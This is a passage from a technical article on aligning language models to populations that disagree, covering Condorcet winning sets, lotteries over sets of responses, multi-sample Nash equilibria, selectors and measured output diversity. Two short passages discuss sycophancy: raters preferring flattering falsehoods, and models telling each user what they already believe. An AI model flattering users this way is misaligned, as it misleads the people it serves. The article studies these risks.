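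This still requires a list of responses and a lottery over whole sets, but developers normally train a model to write one response at a time. A later section shows how such a model can meet the same guarantee when the developer samples it k times.

Choosing the set at random gives a better guarantee, as it did for single responses. Charikar, Lassota and colleagues (2024) note in *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* that with a fixed set, the share of people who prefer some outside response to every member can be about 2/(k+1), twice as large as with a random set. The next section covers fixed sets.

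### Why no method can guarantee more

The rate k/(k+1) is the best possible for long lists of responses. Cai and Zheng prove this with a population in which all orders of m responses are equally common.

Take any set of k responses and any rival response y. If y is in the set, the model cannot lose. If y is not in the set, y and the members of the set are equally likely to be a random person's favorite among them. The set has at most k different members, so y wins with probability at least 1/(k+1). The model's win rate against y is therefore at most

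k/(k+1) + Pr[the model offers y] × 1/(k+1).

The model has only k places to fill, so the probabilities of offering each of the m responses add up to at most k. At least one response must have a probability of k/m or less. Against that response, the win rate is at most

k/(k+1) + k/(m(k+1)) = k/(k+1) × (1 + 1/m).

For k = 4, this limit is 96% with five responses, 80.8% with 100 and 80.08% with 1,000. The extra term comes entirely from ties, when the model offers the same response as the rival.

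The proof applies to a worst case in which people have nothing in common. A model may do much better in a population that agrees more, and if everybody has the same favorite, one response is enough for a win rate of 100%. But the win rate that a developer can guarantee for any population rises slowly with the number of responses. Guaranteeing 80% takes four responses, 90% takes nine, 95% takes 19, and 99% takes 99.

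### People whose choices are noisy

The guarantee does not require people to have fixed rankings. The first step of the proof needs only that k draws from a lottery lose to one more draw from it at most 1/(k+1) of the time. Cai and Zheng show that this bound also holds for two broader kinds of preference.

The Plackett–Luce model is the Luce model described earlier, with exp(r(y)) as the weight of response y. The language model wins if the person's first pick from all the responses both sides offer comes from its set. In a mixture of such models, different types of people can have different scores r.

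Random utility models are more general. Each response on offer receives a score drawn from a distribution that depends on the person's type and the response, and the person picks the response with the highest score. Special cases include Plackett–Luce, which has a particular kind of noise, and a population with fixed rankings, which has none.

These preference models treat repeated copies of a response differently. Suppose the language model gives A twice, its rival gives B, and people on the whole like A and B equally. With fixed rankings, the second copy of A doesn't help, so the language model's win rate is 1/2. If each copy gets its own random score, the language model has two chances at a high score, and its win rate is 2/3. Giving A nine times would raise the win rate to 9/10.

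A win rate of k/(k+1) is therefore much less impressive under this second assumption, since a model can reach it in this example by repeating itself. Independent scores may be reasonable for an automatic judge whose scores fluctuate, but they describe readers poorly, since a reader is unlikely to like a text more because it appears twice. For exact repeats, the version with fixed rankings is the better test of whether a model serves people who disagree.

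All these models assume that a response's score doesn't depend on the other responses in the set, so the proof doesn't apply if, for example, a moderate answer looks better next to an extreme one.

### What "robust" covers

The guarantee holds against every rival response and for every profile. It does not require people's rankings to fit on a line or majorities to be free of cycles. A weaker form holds against rivals that give several responses. Anyone who prefers the rival's set to the model's must prefer at least one of the rival's responses to the model's set, and each of those responses wins at most 1/(k+1) of the time. A model that gives four responses therefore has a win rate of at least 60% against a rival that gives two.

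In practice, "every rival response" means every response on the list that people ranked. The study that produced Meta's *Community Alignment* dataset shows how narrow such lists can be. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 language models on the same everyday prompts. People in every country differed widely in how traditional or secular their values were, and in how much they emphasized self-expression over physical and economic security.

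The models' responses mostly expressed secular and self-expressive values. When the researchers drew four responses from the same model, only 15% of the sets on average contained a response with traditional values, and 30% contained one that emphasized security. Asking the model to write four responses with diverse values at once raised these figures to 60% and 53%. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model classified the responses, with an accuracy of 80% to 91% on labeled examples. A lottery can formally satisfy the guarantee without serving a religious user if nobody writes the response that user would like best.

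The lottery also depends on the profile, so the guarantee holds only for the rankings used to compute the lottery. For example, the lottery above for the necklace prompt leaves out C 43% of the time. If everyone later ranked C first, the lottery's win rate against C would be only 57%, below the two thirds guaranteed for k = 2.

False rankings do the same kind of damage, but only to a limited extent. Each person contributes to the win rate in proportion to their share of the population, so if 5% of the rankings are false, the true win rate is at most five percentage points below the one calculated from the reported rankings. There is still an incentive to lie, since a small group may care a great deal about getting its own response into the set.

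The guarantee also doesn't distinguish between what people like and what is good for them. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) cite evidence that human raters sometimes prefer well-written agreement to a correct answer that contradicts them. If 11% of people like a flattering falsehood best, a model that gives nine responses must sometimes include it. Larger sets make this worse, because the threshold for inclusion falls as k rises.

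A developer can remove unacceptable responses from the list before calculating the lottery. The guarantee then applies only to the rivals that remain, which seems the right way to use it. But somebody has to decide what to remove, and they can't do that from the rankings alone.

### Someone has to choose well

The win rate assumes that each person ends up with their favorite response in the set. Cai and Zheng acknowledge that people may not want to read many responses and that an automatic selector can make mistakes. This objection is serious because the benefit of a diverse set depends on choosing well from it. Suppose ten equally large groups each have a different favorite response, and the model offers nine of those ten, chosen at random. Someone who always picks the response they like best from the set gets their overall favorite 90% of the time, compared with 10% for someone who picks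 at random.

Reading nine responses as long as the long necklace answer, which has 356 words, would take about 13 minutes at 240 words per minute. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) compares people who saw one response with people who saw many, and finds no statistically significant increase in reported mental effort. However, it also suggests that participants may not have engaged closely with all the responses, so some could have skipped the one they would have liked best.

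Automatic selectors spare users from reading several responses, but they have to predict each user's taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,830 pairs of responses, where one response met a particular user's criteria and the other was designed not to. The best selector, Gemini-3-Flash, chose correctly for 72% to 76% of the pairs, depending on the topic. Five reward models trained for personalization scored between 49% and 68%, where guessing would give 50%.

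The general-purpose models in this test received no information about the user, so they could succeed only where the user's criteria matched common taste. A selector given such information could do better, although adding a user's raw history made standard reward models worse. However, the test may have been easier than real selection, because human evaluators also gave the wrong responses somewhat lower marks for general quality, which gave the selectors an extra clue.

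A selector with 75% accuracy can cancel the benefit of offering a second response. If the selector's errors are independent of the rival's response, then in the worst case, where a wrong pick always loses, the guarantee for k = 2 falls from 2/3 to 0.75 × 2/3 = 1/2. A maximal lottery already guarantees 1/2 with a single response.

The loss is smaller when all orders of a long list are equally common. In a third of cases, both of the model's responses beat the rival's, so either choice wins. In another third, only one does, and the selector picks it 75% of the time. The win rate is therefore about 58%, which preserves half of the gain from offering two responses.

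Larger sets give a selector more chances to make a mistake. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tests language models on tasks such as medical diagnosis and scientific classification, giving them between 5 and 160 options, exactly one of them correct. Accuracy falls on every dataset as the number of options grows. Because these tasks have correct answers, the result is only indirect evidence about matters of taste, but it suggests that a developer should measure the selector's accuracy at the intended k before relying on the theoretical rate.

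The guarantee also depends on how the product presents the set. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns that an interface can reduce a model's diverse output to a single voice. If a product blends four responses into one summary, the guarantee for the four doesn't apply to the summary, because it is a new response that nobody ranked.

Vishwarupe and colleagues object more broadly that users see individual responses in a conversation, not sets of them. They argue that a model can represent many views across its output and still tell each user what that user already believes. A perfect automatic selector could have this effect, because it would give each user the response they like best, which is the aim of the guarantee, and hide the others.

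## Fixed sets of responses that no rival beats

The lotteries in the previous section show different sets of responses to different users. A product could instead show everyone the same few. For the necklace prompt, the best fixed pair is A and B, since only the 25% of people who rank C first prefer C to both. For each of the other pairs, more people prefer the omitted response to both members, but still fewer than half. Each response on its own, however, loses a majority vote to another.

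Elkind, Lang and Saffidine studied such sets in papers from 2011 and 2015. In a Condorcet winning set, at most half of all people prefer any given outside response to every member. More generally, a set is α-undominated if, for each outside response, at most a share α of people prefer it to every member. A Condorcet winning set is therefore ½-undominated, and the pair A and B is 0.25-undominated. (Some papers require a share strictly below α, which matters only when a share exactly equals the limit.)

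The sets can be small because different members can satisfy different people. A stricter definition would require that, for each outside response, some single member beats it in a majority vote. Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025) note in *A Few Good Choices* that no fixed number of responses can meet this requirement in every population. Even if the required support is lowered to 49%, the best bound they cite is 3,927 responses.

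A model that always gives the same α-undominated set has a win rate of at least 1 − α against every rival. If the model draws its set from a lottery, the same bound holds for its average win rate over the draws. Cai and Zheng therefore describe a (k, f(k))-robustly aligned policy as a randomized undominated set with α = 1 − f(k). Their best general guarantee, k/(k+1), corresponds to α = 1/(k+1).

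### What fixing the set costs

Using a fixed set instead of a lottery can double the share of people who prefer something else. Suppose a developer must choose one of six responses, and six rankings are equally common: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6; then 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 1; and so on around the cycle. Whichever response the developer fixes, five people in six prefer the one just before it in the cycle. With 100 responses, the share is 99%. If a lottery picks each response equally often, the average share of people who prefer any given rival to the response picked is below 50%.

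The same idea works for larger sets. Suppose people form two equally large groups, each with its own list of 100 responses. Each group ranks its own list above the other group's, and its members' rankings rotate around that list as before. A set of three responses cannot include two from each list, so one group gets at most one. If it gets one, 99% of that group, or 49.5% of everybody, prefer the response just before it on the list to all three. If it gets none, the whole group, or half of everybody, prefers any response from its own list to all three.

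Choosing the three responses by lottery does much better than fixing them. A coin toss decides which group gets two responses and which gets one. The two are spaced evenly around their group's list, and the starting point in each list is random. On average, only about 19% of people then prefer any given rival to the chosen set.

If k is odd and there are (k+1)/2 groups, a fixed set of k responses again leaves some group with at most one response, so almost 2/(k+1) of all people can prefer the same outside response. *Elections, Fractional Dichromatic Number and Domination in Tournaments and Digraphs* (Colinot and Newman, 2026) gives constructions for both odd and even k. No general limit for fixed sets can therefore be lower than 2/(k+1), and Charikar and colleagues conjecture that some fixed set always achieves this limit.

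### When two responses are not enough

The example for two responses nests cycles inside a cycle. Suppose A, B and C are now three kinds of necklace answer, each with five versions. A third of people rank the kinds A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Within each kind, the five versions rotate independently of the order of the kinds, which makes 15 equally common rankings of 15 responses.

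If both chosen responses are of the same kind, two thirds of people prefer every response of the previous kind in the cycle to both of them. For example, people who rank the kinds B, C, A or C, A, B prefer any C to any A. If the developer chooses one A and one B, two thirds of people prefer every A to every B, and four fifths of those people also prefer the version of A just before the chosen one to the chosen A. So 8/15 of people, or about 53%, prefer this version to both chosen responses. The other mixed pairs fail in the same way.

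### Turning a lottery into one set

A good lottery's guarantee is an average over its sets. Each set can still have its own strong rival, as the rotating rankings show, so drawing one set from the lottery and keeping it may not be enough.

Jiang, Munagala and Wang solved this problem in 2020 by using the lottery as a measuring stick. They started from a stable lottery, which is the lottery over sets whose existence Cheng and colleagues had proved. As Charikar and colleagues summarize the method, it builds a set of k responses in stages:

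1. Take a stable lottery over sets of k/2 responses. For every rival, the average share of people who prefer it to the drawn set is below 2/k.
2. Draw a set. It falls in the worst quarter of the lottery for each person with a probability of at most one quarter, so some set does so for at most a quarter of people. Keep that set.
3. Anyone outside that quarter who prefers a rival to the set must also prefer it to at least a quarter of the lottery. If a share s of people do, the rival's average share is at least s/4. Since this is below 2/k, s is below 8/k.
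4. Repeat the process for the remaining quarter of people with k/4 more responses, which adds less than 4/k to the share who may prefer the rival. Then continue with k/8, and so on.

The stages use at most k responses in total, and the shares add up to less than 16/k. With k = 32, that total is less than half, so there is always a Condorcet winning set of 32 responses, however long the list is.

Charikar and colleagues reduced 32 to six. They drew the whole set at once, because with so few responses there is little left to divide into stages. They also measured how well each person likes the set relative to the lottery, instead of only checking whether it falls in the worst quarter. Finally, they changed the game that produces the lottery, so that the opponent must name both a rival and a group of people of size α, and scores only within that group. This restriction allows a better lottery.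 Their main theorem says that an α-undominated set of k responses exists whenever

α / (1 − ln α) ≥ 2/(k+1).

For α = ½, this requires k to be at least 5.77, so six responses are enough. For two responses, it gives an α of roughly 80%. That guarantee is weak, but previously nobody had ruled out populations in which, for every pair of responses, 99% of people prefer some other response to both.

### Five responses and an imaginary market

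Song and colleagues improved the result to five by deriving their lottery from a market. In economics, a Lindahl equilibrium is a way to pay for something shared, such as a park. Each person has their own price, set so that everyone asks for the same amount. The classical version needs numerical utilities, which rankings do not contain. Song and Nguyen (2026), in *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting*, adapt it to rankings by making incomes random. Each person draws an income and buys their favorite response among those they can afford, so their purchases form a lottery. A producer chooses the lottery that earns the most and offers it to everybody. In equilibrium, each person's purchases match the producer's lottery, except for responses that cost that person nothing.

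Suppose incomes are close to 1 with probability β and close to 0 otherwise. A person with a high income buys from the part of the lottery they like best. Any response they prefer to one of those purchases must cost them about 1, or they would have bought it instead. Average income is about β, so the producer earns at most about β per person. If more than a share β of people faced a price of about 1 for the same response, the producer could earn more by offering only that response. So at most about a share β of people can prefer any given response to one of the purchases they would make with a high income.

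Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026), in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*, obtain such a lottery without the market. A person counts as keen on a response if they prefer it to a random draw from the lottery more than 1 − β of the time. The responses a person is keen on have a total probability of at most β, so the share of people keen on a response drawn from the lottery is at most β on average. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that some lottery draws only responses that the most people are keen on. For that lottery, the largest share of people keen on any response equals the average share, so it is at most β.

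The rest of the proof is short. Draw k responses independently from this lottery. For any one person, each draw has a probability of at least β of being so good that the person is keen on everything they like better. All k draws fail this test with probability at most (1 − β)ᵏ, so some set of k responses fails it for at most that share of people. Anyone who prefers an outside response to the whole set either belongs to that share or is keen on the outside response. Adding the two shares gives

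α = β + (1 − β)ᵏ.

This is smallest when k(1 − β)ᵏ⁻¹ = 1. For k = 5, the best β is about 0.331, and α = 0.331 + 0.134 = 0.465, so five responses are always enough. For k = 4, the best β is about 0.370, and α = 0.370 + 0.157, or about 0.53, so this argument does not prove that four are enough.

The table gives the largest share of people who may prefer an outside response. The lottery figures are averages over the sets it draws.

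| Responses | Lottery over sets | Fixed set, proved | Fixed set, conjectured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 62% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 53% | 40% |
| 5 | 17% | 46.5% | 33% |
| 9 | 10% | 32% | 20% |

A method that goes back to the people poorly served by the first draws gives a limit of about 4.91/k. This improves on the formula above only for sets of about 58 or more responses, which is far more than anyone would read.

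### Three, four or five?

Nobody has yet proved that three or four responses always suffice, or found a population that needs four. Colinot and Newman describe the question as open, as do Zilberstein, Martins and Berker (2026) in *MILP the Gap*. The research organization Epoch AI includes it among its unsolved problems, under the title *Condorcet Winning Sets*. The task is to find rankings in which every set of three fails, and a program checks any proposed answer.

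The conjectured limit for three responses is exactly one half. It could not be lower, because the example with two groups already reaches 49.5% and longer lists bring it arbitrarily close to 50%. A population that pushed the figure even slightly above 50% would disprove the conjecture.

Colinot and Newman showed that the question is equivalent to one about directed graphs, which are networks of points joined by arrows. They first considered graphs in which exactly one arrow joins each pair of points. ChatGPT produced a proof that these graphs cannot provide a counterexample, but Colinot and Newman call it "inscrutable" and prove only a weaker statement themselves. Their equivalence covers a wider class of graphs, where the search for a counterexample remains open.

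More is known when preferences have a simple structure. *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (2026) shows that four candidates are enough to form a set that no rival beats when people and candidates are points on a plane and everyone prefers closer candidates. This could fit a prompt on which people differ in two respects, such as length and caution, but open-ended answers usually differ in more than two.

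#### Short lists

People rank only a few responses in practice, and for short lists the worst case is known. Zilberstein and colleagues treat the population as a set of shares, one for each possible ranking, so the result does not depend on the number of people. They then use a computer to search for the shares that make even the best fixed set as bad as possible. The table shows what fraction of people may prefer an outside response in the worst case. A range means that the computer ran out of time before finding the exact value.

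| Responses on the list | Best fixed pair | Best fixed set of three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 47% | 30% |
| 6 | 50% | 33% |
| 7 | 52% | 35–40% |
| 8 | 53–60% | 38–44% |

When a list has up to eight responses, there is always a set of three that no other response beats. CoVal has four responses per prompt, so there is always a pair for which at most 40% of participants prefer any given outside response to both members. This holds even with CoVal's many ties, as long as a tie counts in favor of the set. Breaking the ties at random produces strict rankings, for which such a pair exists. Anyone who preferred an outside response to both members before the ties were broken still does afterward.

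Like the guarantee for lotteries, these figures cover only the responses that people ranked.

### Fixed sets in a product

For a common question, a fixed set lets the developer check every response before anyone sees it, and everyone who asks the question gets the same choices. But the same people may miss out every time. If the product always shows A and B, the 25% who want C never see it, while the lottery over pairs in the previous section includes C 57% of the time.

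A Condorcet winning set is also a fairly low standard for a product. A set of five that meets the proved limit could still leave 46% of people preferring the same omitted response to all five. A developer with complete rankings should look for the set with the smallest α, rather than stopping at the first set whose α is below one half.

Song and colleagues define a stricter kind of set for people who read several answers to compare them. For each response outside the set, a majority of people must prefer at least t members of the set to it. For t = 2, they prove that 19 responses are always enough and that four are sometimes too few. These bounds are far apart, but they suggest that a set designed for choosing one answer may be too small for comparing several.

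#### Finding the set

The fixed-point theorem shows that a suitable lottery exists but doesn't give an efficient way to find it. Peters (2026), in *Two Observations on Metric Distortion and Condorcet Winning Sets*, notes that every known construction whose size does not grow with the list similarly lacks an efficient method. Whether an efficient algorithm for finding such small sets exists remains an open question.

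For short lists, a computer can check every possible set. Twenty responses, for example, form 15,504 sets of five. For longer lists, Elkind, Lang and Saffidine's original method picks the response that wins the most majority contests, removes every response it beats, and repeats with the rest. Each round removes at least half of the remaining rivals, so a list of 1,000 needs at most ten picks. However, the method requires the majority result for every pair, and the set of picks grows with the list.

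Song and Nguyen also consider the case where incomes in their market are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A linear program can then compute the lottery efficiently for a list of manageable size, but the guarantee is weaker. α is about 11.6/k, so it takes 24 responses to bring α below one half.

#### From a set to a trained model

Even an efficient algorithm would only select from responses that people had already ranked for one prompt. A language model has to answer prompts for which nobody has ranked any responses, so it must learn what makes a good set and write one. Cai and Zheng point out that training a model to produce whole sets is nonstandard and that the number of possible sets grows exponentially with k. Such a model is also slower to run because it cannot write the responses in parallel.

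Sampling an ordinary model several times avoids these drawbacks, but independent samples do not reliably include every response in a fixed set. If a model gives A half the time and B the other half, two samples include both only half the time. If it gives five responses equally often, five samples include all of them less than 4% of the time.

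## Reaching the guarantee by sampling one model several times

A developer could train an ordinary model, which writes one response at a time, and sample it k times. Independent samples are a poor way to reproduce a particular set of responses, but a high average win rate may not require any particular set. Cai and Zheng prove that sampling this way can reach an average win rate of k/(k+1), the best that any lottery over sets can guarantee.

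An ordinary policy over m possible responses needs only m probabilities, while a lottery over sets may need up to mᵏ. Learning such a lottery through self-play also takes two models, one that writes sets and one that writes single rival responses.

### More samples from an NLHF model

Sampling a model several times only helps if the model was trained for it. Suppose 51% of people prefer A to B and 49% prefer B to A. NLHF without a KL penalty always gives A, so all k samples are A. The win rate against a rival that always gives B is then 51%, however large k is. With a narrower majority, the win rate can be arbitrarily close to 50%.

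This result depends on how NLHF counts ties. If a tie is half a win, as Munos and colleagues count it, A is the better choice whatever the rival does. Cai and Zheng write the game with ties as full wins, but when people rank just two texts, the solution to that version gives A 51% of the time. Their claim that NLHF always gives A therefore holds only if a tie is half a win.

Extra samples do help when a model trained with NLHF already gives varied answers. For the necklace prompt, one sample from the maximal lottery has a win rate of at least 60% against every response, and two samples have a win rate of at least 74%.

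A KL penalty can also preserve some variety. In the 51–49 case, if the starting model gives A and B equally often and β = 0.01, four samples have a win rate of 86% against B. But if the starting model gives A a thousand times as often as B, Vojnović's formula implies that the trained model gives B about once in 2,700 answers, so four samples almost never include B.

### A game with k + 1 players

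Cai and Zheng change the game so that each player faces k opponents at once. Each of the k + 1 players chooses a policy and draws one response from it. A player's payoff is the probability that a random person strictly prefers that player's response to all k of the others.

This rewards responses that serve people the other players have missed. In the 51–49 case, if everyone else gives A, a player who also gives A ties and earns nothing, while a player who gives B wins with 49% of people. The reward for B falls as more players give B.

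We need an equilibrium in which every player uses the same policy. To see that one exists, take any policy π and let g(y) be the probability that response y beats k independent samples from π. Add a small multiple of g(y) to the probability of each response y, then replace the result with the nearest list of probabilities that adds up to one. This gives a new policy that changes continuously with π. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this map leaves at least one policy π* unchanged.

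At π*, every response the policy uses must have the same value of g, and no unused response can have a higher value. Otherwise, the adjustment would have shifted probability towards the better response. So no policy can do better against k samples from π* than π* itself, which makes π* a symmetric equilibrium.

The guarantee then takes two steps:

1. By the same symmetry as in the proof for lotteries over sets, one draw from π* strictly beats k others with probability at most 1/(k+1). One player's payoff is therefore at most 1/(k+1).
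2. Since π* is an equilibrium, no rival response earns more than this against the other k samples. The k samples therefore have a win rate of at least k/(k+1) against every rival.

The players could also settle on different policies. If everyone prefers A and k = 2, it is an equilibrium for two players to give A and one to give B, because the player giving B cannot win with either response. Training a single shared policy excludes such outcomes.

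Charikar, Tan and colleagues (2025) independently proved the result for rankings in *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond*, using the minimax theorem. In their game, one side chooses a policy to sample k times and the other chooses a single rival response. The key step is to show that drawing all k samples from one policy, picked at random from several, is never better than drawing them from the average of those policies.

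For example, suppose one policy satisfies a person 20% of the time and another does so 80% of the time. If we pick one of the policies by coin toss and draw two responses from it, at least one response satisfies the person 66% of the time. If we instead draw both responses from the average of the two policies, at least one does so 75% of the time.

### What the equilibrium policy gives people

In the 51–49 case, let p be the probability of A. A rival that gives B wins only among the 49%, and only if all k samples are A, so it wins with probability 0.49pᵏ. A rival that gives A wins with probability 0.51(1 − p)ᵏ. At equilibrium these are equal, so

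p/(1 − p) = (0.51/0.49)^(1/k).

For k = 2, p is about 0.505, and either rival wins about 12.5% of the time. The model's worst win rate is therefore about 87.5%, compared with 51% for NLHF.

The equilibrium for the necklace prompt with k = 2 gives A about 38% of the time, B 34% and C 28%. The table compares ways to offer two responses.

| Method for the necklace prompt | Lowest win rate against one response |
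|---|---|
| Maximal lottery, sampled twice | 74% |
| Always A and B | 75% |
| Equilibrium policy, sampled twice | 82% |
| Best lottery over pairs | 89% |

Independent sampling loses seven percentage points here because the two samples are the same about a third of the time.

This loss remains with longer lists. Charikar and colleagues give an example with rotating rankings, in which many responses sit around a circle and people start at evenly spaced points, preferring whichever response comes first clockwise. If the model always offers two responses on opposite sides of the circle, starting from a random point, the average clockwise distance from a person to the first offered response is a quarter of the circle. The model has a win rate of about 3/4 against any rival. With two independent samples, the average distance is a third of the circle, and the best possible guarantee is about 2/3.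 Independent sampling has the same worst-case guarantee as a lottery over sets, but it can do noticeably worse in a particular population.

#### Many versions of two answers

The 87.5% in the 51–49 case is well above the guaranteed 2/3 because ties are common when there are only two texts. A model can usually word the same answer in many ways. Suppose A and B are two kinds of answer, each with a very large number of versions, and that people rank the versions of each kind in independent random orders. Everyone still prefers all versions of one kind to all versions of the other. The worst win rate is then exactly k/(k+1), and the equilibrium policy gives an answer of kind A this often:

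| Samples (k) | 51% prefer A | 60% prefer A | 80% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 53% | 80% | 100% |
| 4 | 51% | 64% | 100% |
| 9 | 51% | 60% | 83% |

A policy trained for one sample gives only the majority's kind of answer, as under NLHF. As the number of samples, k, grows, the policy gets closer to giving each group a share of answers proportional to its size. But a minority of no more than 1/(k+1) never gets its kind of answer, so a policy trained for four samples never gives a 20% minority the kind it prefers.

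Charikar and colleagues prove a more general result about proportionality. Suppose a share s of people prefer some response outside a group to every response in it. A policy that meets the guarantee, with ties broken at random, then gives the group a total probability of at most 1 − s, plus an error that shrinks roughly like √(log k / k). This error is large for small k, so the bound is weak for products that show people three or four answers.

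### Why pairwise comparisons are not enough

NLHF needs only the share of people who prefer one response to another. The game with k + 1 players needs the share who prefer a response to all k others, which cannot be calculated from pairwise shares.

Profiles X and Y from the section on collecting rankings have identical pairwise shares, but for k = 2 the equilibrium policy returns B a third of the time in X and about 17% of the time in Y, where no one ranks B first.

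Complete rankings provide the missing information. CoVal's rankings of four responses are enough for k up to 3, and InstructGPT's rankings of nine would be enough for k up to 8. People could also pick their favorite from sets of k + 1 responses, which is less work than ranking them. A reward model or preference model trained only on separate pairs can't provide this information unless it can also infer which judgments tend to come from the same people.

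### Drawing a different number of samples

A developer may train a policy for k samples and then show people a different number, l. Cai and Zheng prove that any policy that reaches a win rate of k/(k+1) with k samples has a win rate of at least min(k, l)/(k+1) with l samples. When l is less than k, this holds because extra samples have diminishing returns, so the first l samples contribute at least l/k of the win rate. Drawing more than k samples never lowers the win rate, but the guarantee stays at k/(k+1).

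The guarantee is weak when people see fewer samples than planned. A policy trained for five samples has a guaranteed win rate of only 1/6 if people see one. In the earlier example, 100 people have different favorites and the same second choice, y. A policy can meet the guarantee for five samples by giving y 30% of the time and spreading the rest evenly over the favorites, but a single sample then has a win rate of 31% against always giving y. A model that always gives y would serve people who read only one response much better, so the developer needs to know how many responses people will read.

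#### Rivals that also give several responses

The earlier guarantee against rivals that give several responses also holds for the equilibrium policy. When sampled k times, the policy has a win rate of at least (k+1−l)/(k+1) against any rival that gives l responses, even if the rival coordinates them. No method can guarantee more than k/(k+l), and the best possible guarantee between these two bounds is still unknown. For four samples against two responses, the bounds are 60% and 67%.

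If the rival also draws its l responses independently from one policy, Cai and Zheng close the gap with a different training objective, and some policy guarantees a win rate of k/(k+l). To see why, suppose both sides use the same policy and ties for best are broken at random. A person's favorite among all k + l samples is then equally likely to be any of them, so it belongs to the model with probability k/(k+l). Counting ties as full wins can only raise the model's win rate.

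The minimax theorem turns this into a guarantee against every rival policy, but it requires the model's win rate to be concave in the model's policy and convex in the rival's. For one person, suppose the rival's best response is fixed. If one sample from the model falls short of it with probability z, all k fall short with probability zᵏ, so the model's win rate is 1 − zᵏ, which is concave in the model's policy. Now suppose the model's best response is fixed. The model wins only if none of the rival's l samples beats that response. If one sample fails to beat it with probability w, the model's win rate is wˡ, which is convex in the rival's policy. Each side therefore does at least as well by averaging several policies into one as by choosing among them at random.

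### Training one model against itself

Cai and Zheng show that a developer can train one model for both sides of the game between k samples and l samples, even though the game is not symmetric unless k = l. When both sides use the same policy and ties are broken at random, the side with k samples always has a win rate of k/(k+l). This win rate stays the same if both sides make the same small change, so the effect of the change on one side exactly cancels its effect on the other. Two players who start with the same policy and use the same gradient-based update will therefore make identical changes, and the developer only has to store one policy.

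To score a response in training, we combine it with k − 1 other samples from the model and estimate how often people prefer this set to l further samples. A response gets credit for making the set win when it would otherwise have lost. With k = l = 1, the score is the ordinary NLHF win rate.

The learning guarantees differ in what the developer must store and how quickly they take effect:

- For the game with k + 1 players, the adjustment in the existence proof is also a training step, known as projected gradient ascent. If repeated steps settle on a policy, that policy is a symmetric equilibrium. But the theorem does not say that they will settle.
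- If the players use a no-regret learning method, the developer can store every version of the policy, choose one at random for each prompt and draw all k samples from it. A no-regret method is one whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The win rate comes within ε of k/(k+1) after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², so halving the shortfall takes four times as many rounds and stored versions.
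- For the game between k samples and l samples, the latest version of the policy converges to a solution, so the developer can discard older versions. The proof gives no rate of convergence.

Choosing a new stored version for each of the k samples slightly improves the second method. By the averaging argument of Charikar and colleagues, this does at least as well on average as drawing all k from the same version. It also produces more varied sets.

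The third result adapts *COMAL* (2024), an algorithm for finding the NLHF equilibrium. Its developers tested it in synthetic and realistic settings. The algorithm solves the game with a KL penalty, makes the solution the new reference model, and repeats. Resetting the reference keeps the penalty from permanently tying the result to the original model. Setting l = 1 gives the original robust alignment problem, so this is the most practical of the three options.

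The convergence result covers one prompt with a finite list of responses and assumes that the starting model gives every response in the solution a nonzero probability. A language model may meet that condition but write one of those responses only once in 10¹⁴ tries, so sampling would in practice never find it. The developer also needs a reliable way to predict which set a person would prefer. Cai and Zheng report no experiments with language models and leave the performance of their algorithm to future work.

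### Averaging win rates instead

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried a similarly named method on language models in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, which also trains a policy against several opponents. They first define a player's goal as beating the whole group, but their training update averages the player's separate win rates against each opponent.

That difference removes the reward for serving people whom the others have missed. In the 51–49 case, A has a higher average win rate than B no matter how many opponents there are or how they mix A and B. Cai and Zheng point out that the NLHF policy is a symmetric equilibrium of the averaged game. Sampling it several times therefore has the same weakness as before.

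Wu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it, a small instruction-tuned model, for three rounds. A reward model supplied the preferences, and earlier versions of the policy served as opponents. GPT-5-mini judged the results on standard instruction-following benchmarks.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% | 6.87 |
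| INPO, an NLHF method | 56.1% | 48.0% | 6.95 |
| Multiplayer, earlier versions as opponents | 57.3% | 52.3% | 7.03 |

The AlpacaEval score rose from 54.3% with two players to 57.3% with three, but only to 57.4% with four. In a second version, three policies learned from different reward models and played against one another. The best policy reached 59.6% on AlpacaEval, although this version is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

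These are useful gains in the quality of a single answer. Since the averaged game with identical players has the same solution as NLHF, the gains more likely come from steadier training than from a better equilibrium. The benchmarks score one response per prompt, so they do not show whether several samples would satisfy more people. The experiments also used reward models in place of human annotators, and none of the tests measured agreement with a population's rankings.

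### How varied the samples of trained models are

A newer study, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), directly measures how much responses vary under repeated sampling. It drew 16 responses per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summaries, code, stories and questions about values. Averaged over the tasks, the number of effectively different responses among the 16 fell from about 3.4 before post-training to about 1.8 after.

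The researchers compared three lines of training from the same base model. The table shows how much each stage changed the average difference in meaning between responses, as a percentage of the base model's value.

| Line of training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

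Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training on different data. Think's first stage used long reasoning examples generated by only two other models, which may explain why it lost so much variety before preference training began. A better preference game cannot easily restore answers that an earlier stage has made extremely rare. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compares answers from 105 models, describes a similar disagreement in earlier research about whether fine-tuning or preference training causes most of the loss of variety.

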